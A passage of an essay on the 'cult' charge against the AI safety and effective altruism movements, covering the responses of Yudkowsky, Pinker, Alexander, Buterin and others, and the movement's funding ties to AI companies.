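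A legislator can make all these objections without the word "cult", which adds nothing because people with ordinary beliefs also propose similar policies. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. NATO has accepted some risk of nuclear war since 1949 by promising to defend its members. Strategists who support these policies may be badly wrong, but nobody bars them from testifying to Congress. A senator who finds the *Time* essay's airstrike proposal appalling can still vote for independent audits, which many people who want AI regulated support without supporting airstrikes.

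Violence by individuals is a separate matter. Perkins predicted that talk of certain doom would lead to terrorism against data centres or people who work on AI, and saw a "doomsday cult style of thought" in the likely perpetrators. According to Gyges's thread, the man who tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house named Yudkowsky as his main inspiration. Gyges claims to have a recording and offers to produce it, but the thread doesn't include it. If the recording is genuine, it is some evidence for Perkins's prediction and a good reason for Yudkowsky to condemn such attacks as often as he predicts extinction. It would not show that Yudkowsky asked for the attack, since his essay was addressed to governments. Perkins also objected to sharing the essay outside effective altruist and rationalist circles, but keeping it within them would have been worse, because the public can't reject a proposal it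 never hears about.

### Pinker's attack on the forecasts

A reader can test how much an essay's argument depends on who the believers are by imagining that someone outside the AI safety community had made the same prediction, and checking which objections still apply. Most of Gyges's do not. Steven Pinker's November 2026 essay holds up much better, although he plainly thinks the forecasters are being foolish.

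Pinker opens with the scenario in which an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and heads the section "Really? Really?" He points out that its authors had named 2027, then six weeks away, as the single most likely year for such powerful AI to arrive, though their median dates were later. He also observes that Scott Alexander, one of those authors, puts the chance of extinction by AI above the chance that prediction markets give Marco Rubio of winning the next Republican nomination. These points would apply equally to a forecast by the stranger.

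Mocking the scenario is less effective than it looks. A story that specifies the year, the biological weapons and the drones that hunt down survivors is bound to be much less likely than the general claim that AI will somehow kill everyone. Alexander's estimate is for the general claim, so a reader who finds every detail of the story ridiculous still has to decide whether his figure is too high.

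Pinker's arguments about intelligence are more useful. In a satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) awards him a point for treating intelligence as a mechanism and not an elixir. If intelligence is a set of tools for particular problems, a machine could be excellent at mathematics but very bad at running a secret war. Researchers can investigate this by checking whether models that improve at one task also improve at unrelated ones. The notes for a later interview, Shermer's *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026), list similar questions, including whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power and where the estimates of extinction come from.

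Robbins also quotes Pinker's description of Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". The word "moods" is a minor case of Bulverism, since it explains the odds by Alexander's feelings. But Pinker's underlying complaint is that nobody has shown how to derive the odds. Cotra makes the same complaint about companies' safety claims, and it calls for the same remedy here.

The dispute became personal. In October, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California forbids duels. Alexander had accused Pinker of personal attacks on social media, which Pinker denied. Yet Robbins found that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. Even if Alexander is right about the social media posts, he should still explain to Pinker where his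 estimate comes from.

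## How AI safety advocates answer the cult charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the cult charge in 2007, when few people had heard of AI risk. The charge reached a much larger audience in autumn 2026. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the New York Post called effective altruism a "wacky cult".

### Cultishness as a pressure on every group

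In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, Yudkowsky argues that any group with an unusual goal will drift towards cultish behaviour unless its members keep resisting it. He compares this to a house in summer, which stays cool only while the air conditioner runs. Members favour insiders, overpraise the group's idea and stop criticising one another, and this can happen even if the leader is decent and the idea is true. His example is an allegation that Wikipedia's top administrators ran a secret mailing list and had become obsessed with banning critics. If the allegation was true, he says, the cause was ordinary human nature, not a fault in the goal of writing an encyclopedia.

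Yudkowsky would ask how cultish a group is, and in what respects. In science, for example, he asks whether journals favour papers by well-known authors and how well blind review prevents this. A scientist can acknowledge that bias without conceding that science is a cult.

In *Cultish Countercultishness*, written later that month, he describes how arguments about cults usually go. One side finds an item on a checklist that fits the group, the other finds one that doesn't, and neither learns how the group reasons. He adds that a group's cultishness doesn't make its idea false, because good ideas can have foolish followers. Some practices, such as depriving people of sleep or threatening to beat dissenters, are reason enough not to join a group, whether or not it is a cult.

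Yudkowsky suspects that people who nervously ask "This isn't a cult, is it?" are mostly afraid of looking odd, since they wouldn't ask it at a political party's rally. That may be true of some of them, but it is a guess about motives and doesn't answer someone who asks because of the panic attacks at Leverage Research. He also refuses to reassure them, because a real guru would have a reassuring argument ready, and tells them to examine the group's reasoning for themselves. That is reasonable advice for a possible recruit but not much use to a senator's aide who has little time to follow it.

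A reader who commented on the first essay thought it relied too heavily on ordinary human nature and overlooked individual quirks. The objection matters because, if the rationalist community has produced more troubled groups than other communities, a pressure on all groups can't explain the difference. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this when he wrote that teaching people how to think was "an inherently dangerous business" and put his own causes at greater risk.

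It is hard to tell whether the essays helped. Both belong to the *Sequences*, and several people told Asterisk that the *Sequences* supply the raw material for a cult. The same article says that Yudkowsky shows little interest in running one, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages isolation. Leverage and the Zizians still grew out of a community that had these warnings on its own website, though there might have been more such groups without the essays. An outsider with the power to investigate complaints would probably have helped Leverage more than another essay.

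### Arguing the merits

Scott Alexander's October 2026 essay responds to the claim that AI safety is a corporate plot. In different versions of this claim, companies talk about extinction to advertise their products, distract people from present harms, or get rules that shut out smaller rivals. Alexander calls all these stories "clearly false". He argues that experts without company ties are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb. His first argument is the kind of reply that Krabbe and Walton recommended to Wilma, the coal company director.

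Alexander's historical evidence is the most convincing. In 2017 Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could cooperate. That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that might eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. So Amodei didn't invent his worry about an arms race to help Anthropic sell shares. But Hedley now helps to lead Guidelight, one of the nonprofits that Wang accuses of coordinating the campaign for a slowdown. These people have worked on the problem together for years, which supports both Alexander's view that they are sincere and Wang's view that they form a network.

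Alexander is less careful about who counts as independent. He says neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for about ten years before he resigned in 2023. Alexander also lists people who left AI companies to warn the public, but these cases can't show what former employees in general think, since those who left without fears had no reason to announce it. His survey of 1,580 researchers covered mostly academics, so he would need a matching survey of company staff to show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders.

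He also mentions that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried about AI's dangers, runs a $3 billion AI company. LeCun was already dismissing those dangers before he founded the company, though Meta was paying him then. If Amodei's early statements count as evidence of sincerity, LeCun's should too.

Even sincere people may lobby for laws that suit them. The economist Tyler Cowen agrees that the usual theory of regulatory capture doesn't apply to the heads of AI companies. But in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, Cowen (2026) says that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk each believe it would be best for the world if their own company won the race. Each then has both selfish and unselfish reasons to want his company to win. Alexander's evidence of their sincerity is therefore no reason to trust a bill that one of them has drafted.

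In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the people giving the warnings believe them but says that this is no reason for anyone else to. He adds that practically the entire AI safety community belongs to the rationalist community, which is a mild version of the cult charge. Alexander's evidence about Amodei strengthens this charge, because it shows Amodei discussing AI risk with Yudkowsky in 2013. The survey is a better reply to Karpf, since most of the researchers who answered it probably have no ties to the rationalists.

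### New messengers

People in AI safety have tried changing who delivers the message, an approach that brought climate campaigners some success with conservative audiences. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement included no estimate of the risk's size and no call for a particular law, which made it easier for business rivals to agree on it.

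In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. Its signatories included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. This statement is more useful to legislators than the 2023 one because it specifies what the signatories want them to do.

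Bannon's signature shows that someone can fear superintelligence without being an effective altruist. It is weak evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, since Bannon, like most people, relies on experts to judge the danger. Critics can also point out, much as The Dossier did when it "exposed" the origins of Humans First, that AI safety organisations wrote both statements. Critics would find it harder to dismiss an ally with its own reasons for wanting a law. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, for example, supported California's SB 1047, and its members have worried for years about studios using AI to copy their faces and voices.

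Allies who support AI safety measures for other reasons also have demands of their own. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban building data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. The newsletter thought the bill poorly designed and said it was not what AI safety advocates had hoped for. An advocate who mainly wants tests for dangerous models might have to wait until Congress also agreed on electricity prices.

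AI safety advocates disagree about whether to ally with other critics of AI. According to *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, some dismiss these critics as Luddites, while others favour working with them when it is convenient. The essay also complains that groups concerned with lesser risks than extinction have taken over the name "AI safety".

A wider public also includes angrier people. People who worked in AI quickly condemned the attack on Altman's house, but Transformer found Reddit and Instagram users praising the suspect and asking how to contribute to his bail. Because the movement has been accused of inspiring that attack, it has a particular reason to be careful about whom it encourages.

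Researchers could test whether new messengers help by randomly assigning people to receive the same warning from a priest, a union official or an AI researcher. A priest might win support for a law without changing anyone's estimate of the danger.

### Dropping the name

Some people in AI safety avoid the charge by distancing themselves from effective altruism. Scribner notes that neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist, although the company's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. They think the movement pointed them to the right problem, but that a niche ideology makes it harder to build large organisations and political alliances.

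In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, reports a similar attitude among people who work on AI safety. Some of them expect the movement to fade away and don't mind if it does. MacAskill would rather make the transition to advanced AI part of the movement's mission, which would tie effective altruism more closely to AI safety.

AI safety advocates have good reasons to drop the effective altruism (EA) name. A researcher who tests AI models and has no opinion on shrimp welfare shouldn't have to answer for other people's views on it. But critics suspect concealment. Techdirt quotes a writer named Gleiberman, who says the movement's charity for the poor was part of a "brand management" strategy to hide a far more radical aim. Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" whatever its leaders say.

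The argument is hard to settle because effective altruism has no formal membership. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian non-profit, told a reporter at the movement's October conference in New York that effective altruism was based on values, not identity. If so, someone can keep all the values and still truthfully deny being an effective altruist, so a legislator learns very little from the denial. The legislator would learn more by asking who funds that person, whether they ever called themselves an effective altruist, and when and why they stopped.

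Other members have kept the effective altruist name and tried to explain the movement. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the same reporter that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them, and that he saw the attention as a chance to open up. He said effective altruism shouldn't be equated with AI safety, because global health has received much more of the movement's money than AI safety for many years. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, credits the movement with saving about 340,000 lives and says that many members, including some in AI safety, don't expect AI to kill everyone. Olvera thinks much of the movement has kept quiet while a loud minority shapes its reputation.

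This corrects a false picture of what the movement does. But critics who think the movement used global poverty to lure people in may see the talk of saving lives as another example. Robinson's claim about money would be more persuasive with a yearly table of what the main funders spend on each cause. He also cited attendance at the New York conference as a sign that the movement was "on an up", but attendance may reflect supporters' enthusiasm more than any change in outsiders' opinions.

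### Calling the accusers a cult

An AI safety advocate could reply that accelerationism is the real cult, since the definition Marc Andreessen applied to AI risk fits his own manifesto about as well. But this reply would leave his arguments about AI unanswered, which is the same fault the advocate finds in the cult charge.

Vitalik Buterin, the cryptocurrency developer who has funded AI safety work, uses the word "cult" alongside an argument in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He says that people who think superintelligence could destroy the world within three years will naturally ask, when they see AI companies racing to build it, whether this is "some kind of death cult". He then argues against Scott Alexander's opposition to SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that employees who think their company is endangering the world should resign and tell the public, as Jacob Coxon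 did. Alexander wants to leave room for the more responsible companies to build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safer before rivals catch up.

Buterin replies that Alexander's plan is much the same as a nationalist plan to win the race, although it sounds wiser. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys build something dangerous quickly because they don't trust anyone else to have it first. Alexander could answer that it matters whether the leader uses its lead to work on safety. Buterin's objection probably doesn't depend on the words "death cult", since the two can have this argument without them.

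Exposing the accusers' funders is fair within the same limits. Tyler Johnston's investigation of the accounts behind the September backlash gave readers a reason to check their claims. But one argument he tracked was that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary, and naming the investors who benefit from that argument doesn't answer it. A proper answer would explain what liability law misses. For example, courts usually award damages after the harm, and a company may not be able to pay for a catastrophe.

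### Disclosure and ties to the industry

AI safety advocates can answer the part of the cult charge that concerns hidden influence by disclosing their funders and conflicts of interest. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and later led the team that examined its main beliefs about AI. When he left to work on the character of Anthropic's model Claude, he publicly explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), where he also said he had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. Readers of his later work can take these disclosures into account.

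Coxon's resignation went differently. If Goertzel is right that Coxon already held his views when he joined the industry, Coxon could have said so in his first post, which would have left his critics with much less to reveal.

Disclosure can also help opponents by giving them a list of connections to present as a plot, and it doesn't remove a conflict of interest. Ough gives the likely defence of Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, that they invested in Anthropic to help steer a more responsible company than OpenAI. Even if that was their only reason, they still gain when its shares rise.

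Disclosing a conflict of interest may even make advice worse. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the guessers didn't fully correct for the exaggeration. Removing a large conflict is therefore safer than disclosing it. Some effective altruists have suggested that organisations working on sensitive AI policy should refuse large gifts from people who made their money in AI. Other organisations could receive several years' funding in advance, so they could criticise a donor's company without fear of losing their income.

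On 19 November 2026, Connor Williams argued that humanists should take over from effective altruists. Williams said effective altruists were too entangled with AI companies to stop them and too willing to leave the future to AI. The Center for AI Safety, which effective altruism's largest funder had supported, published the article in its *AI Frontiers*.

Plenty of evidence ties the AI safety movement to the AI companies. According to Scribner, Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, Amodei's brother-in-law, now works at Anthropic. Some people close to the movement had seen the problem earlier. In a March 2023 comment on *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* (Akash, 2023), Geoffrey Miller urged effective altruists to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry". *What just happened?* says that the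 AI safety community rarely criticised the companies until recently.

Criticism is easier to find now. On the day Williams's article appeared, Nate Soares, who runs Yudkowsky's institute, posted *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* under the name So8res (2026). He accused the company's leaders of failing to act on their stated beliefs. He said that anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. But Soares belongs to the wing of AI safety that wants development to stop, so he had less to lose by saying this than someone who hopes to work at Anthropic.

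Williams's claim about handing the future to AI is harder to assess. In the same magazine, Dan Hendrycks accuses utilitarians at AI companies of imagining a universe full of blissful AIs and says they might risk human extinction to create it. Some effective altruists may think this way, but many of them work on AI safety because they don't want machines to replace people. A survey could ask effective altruists whether they would accept a future without humans if the AIs in it were happy.

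New leaders would still need money and technical knowledge, and much of both now comes from effective altruists. Governments and foundations without shares in AI companies could provide the money. The knowledge would take longer to replace. A humanist who asked Congress to ban superintelligence would probably have to cite many of the same researchers to show that it was dangerous.
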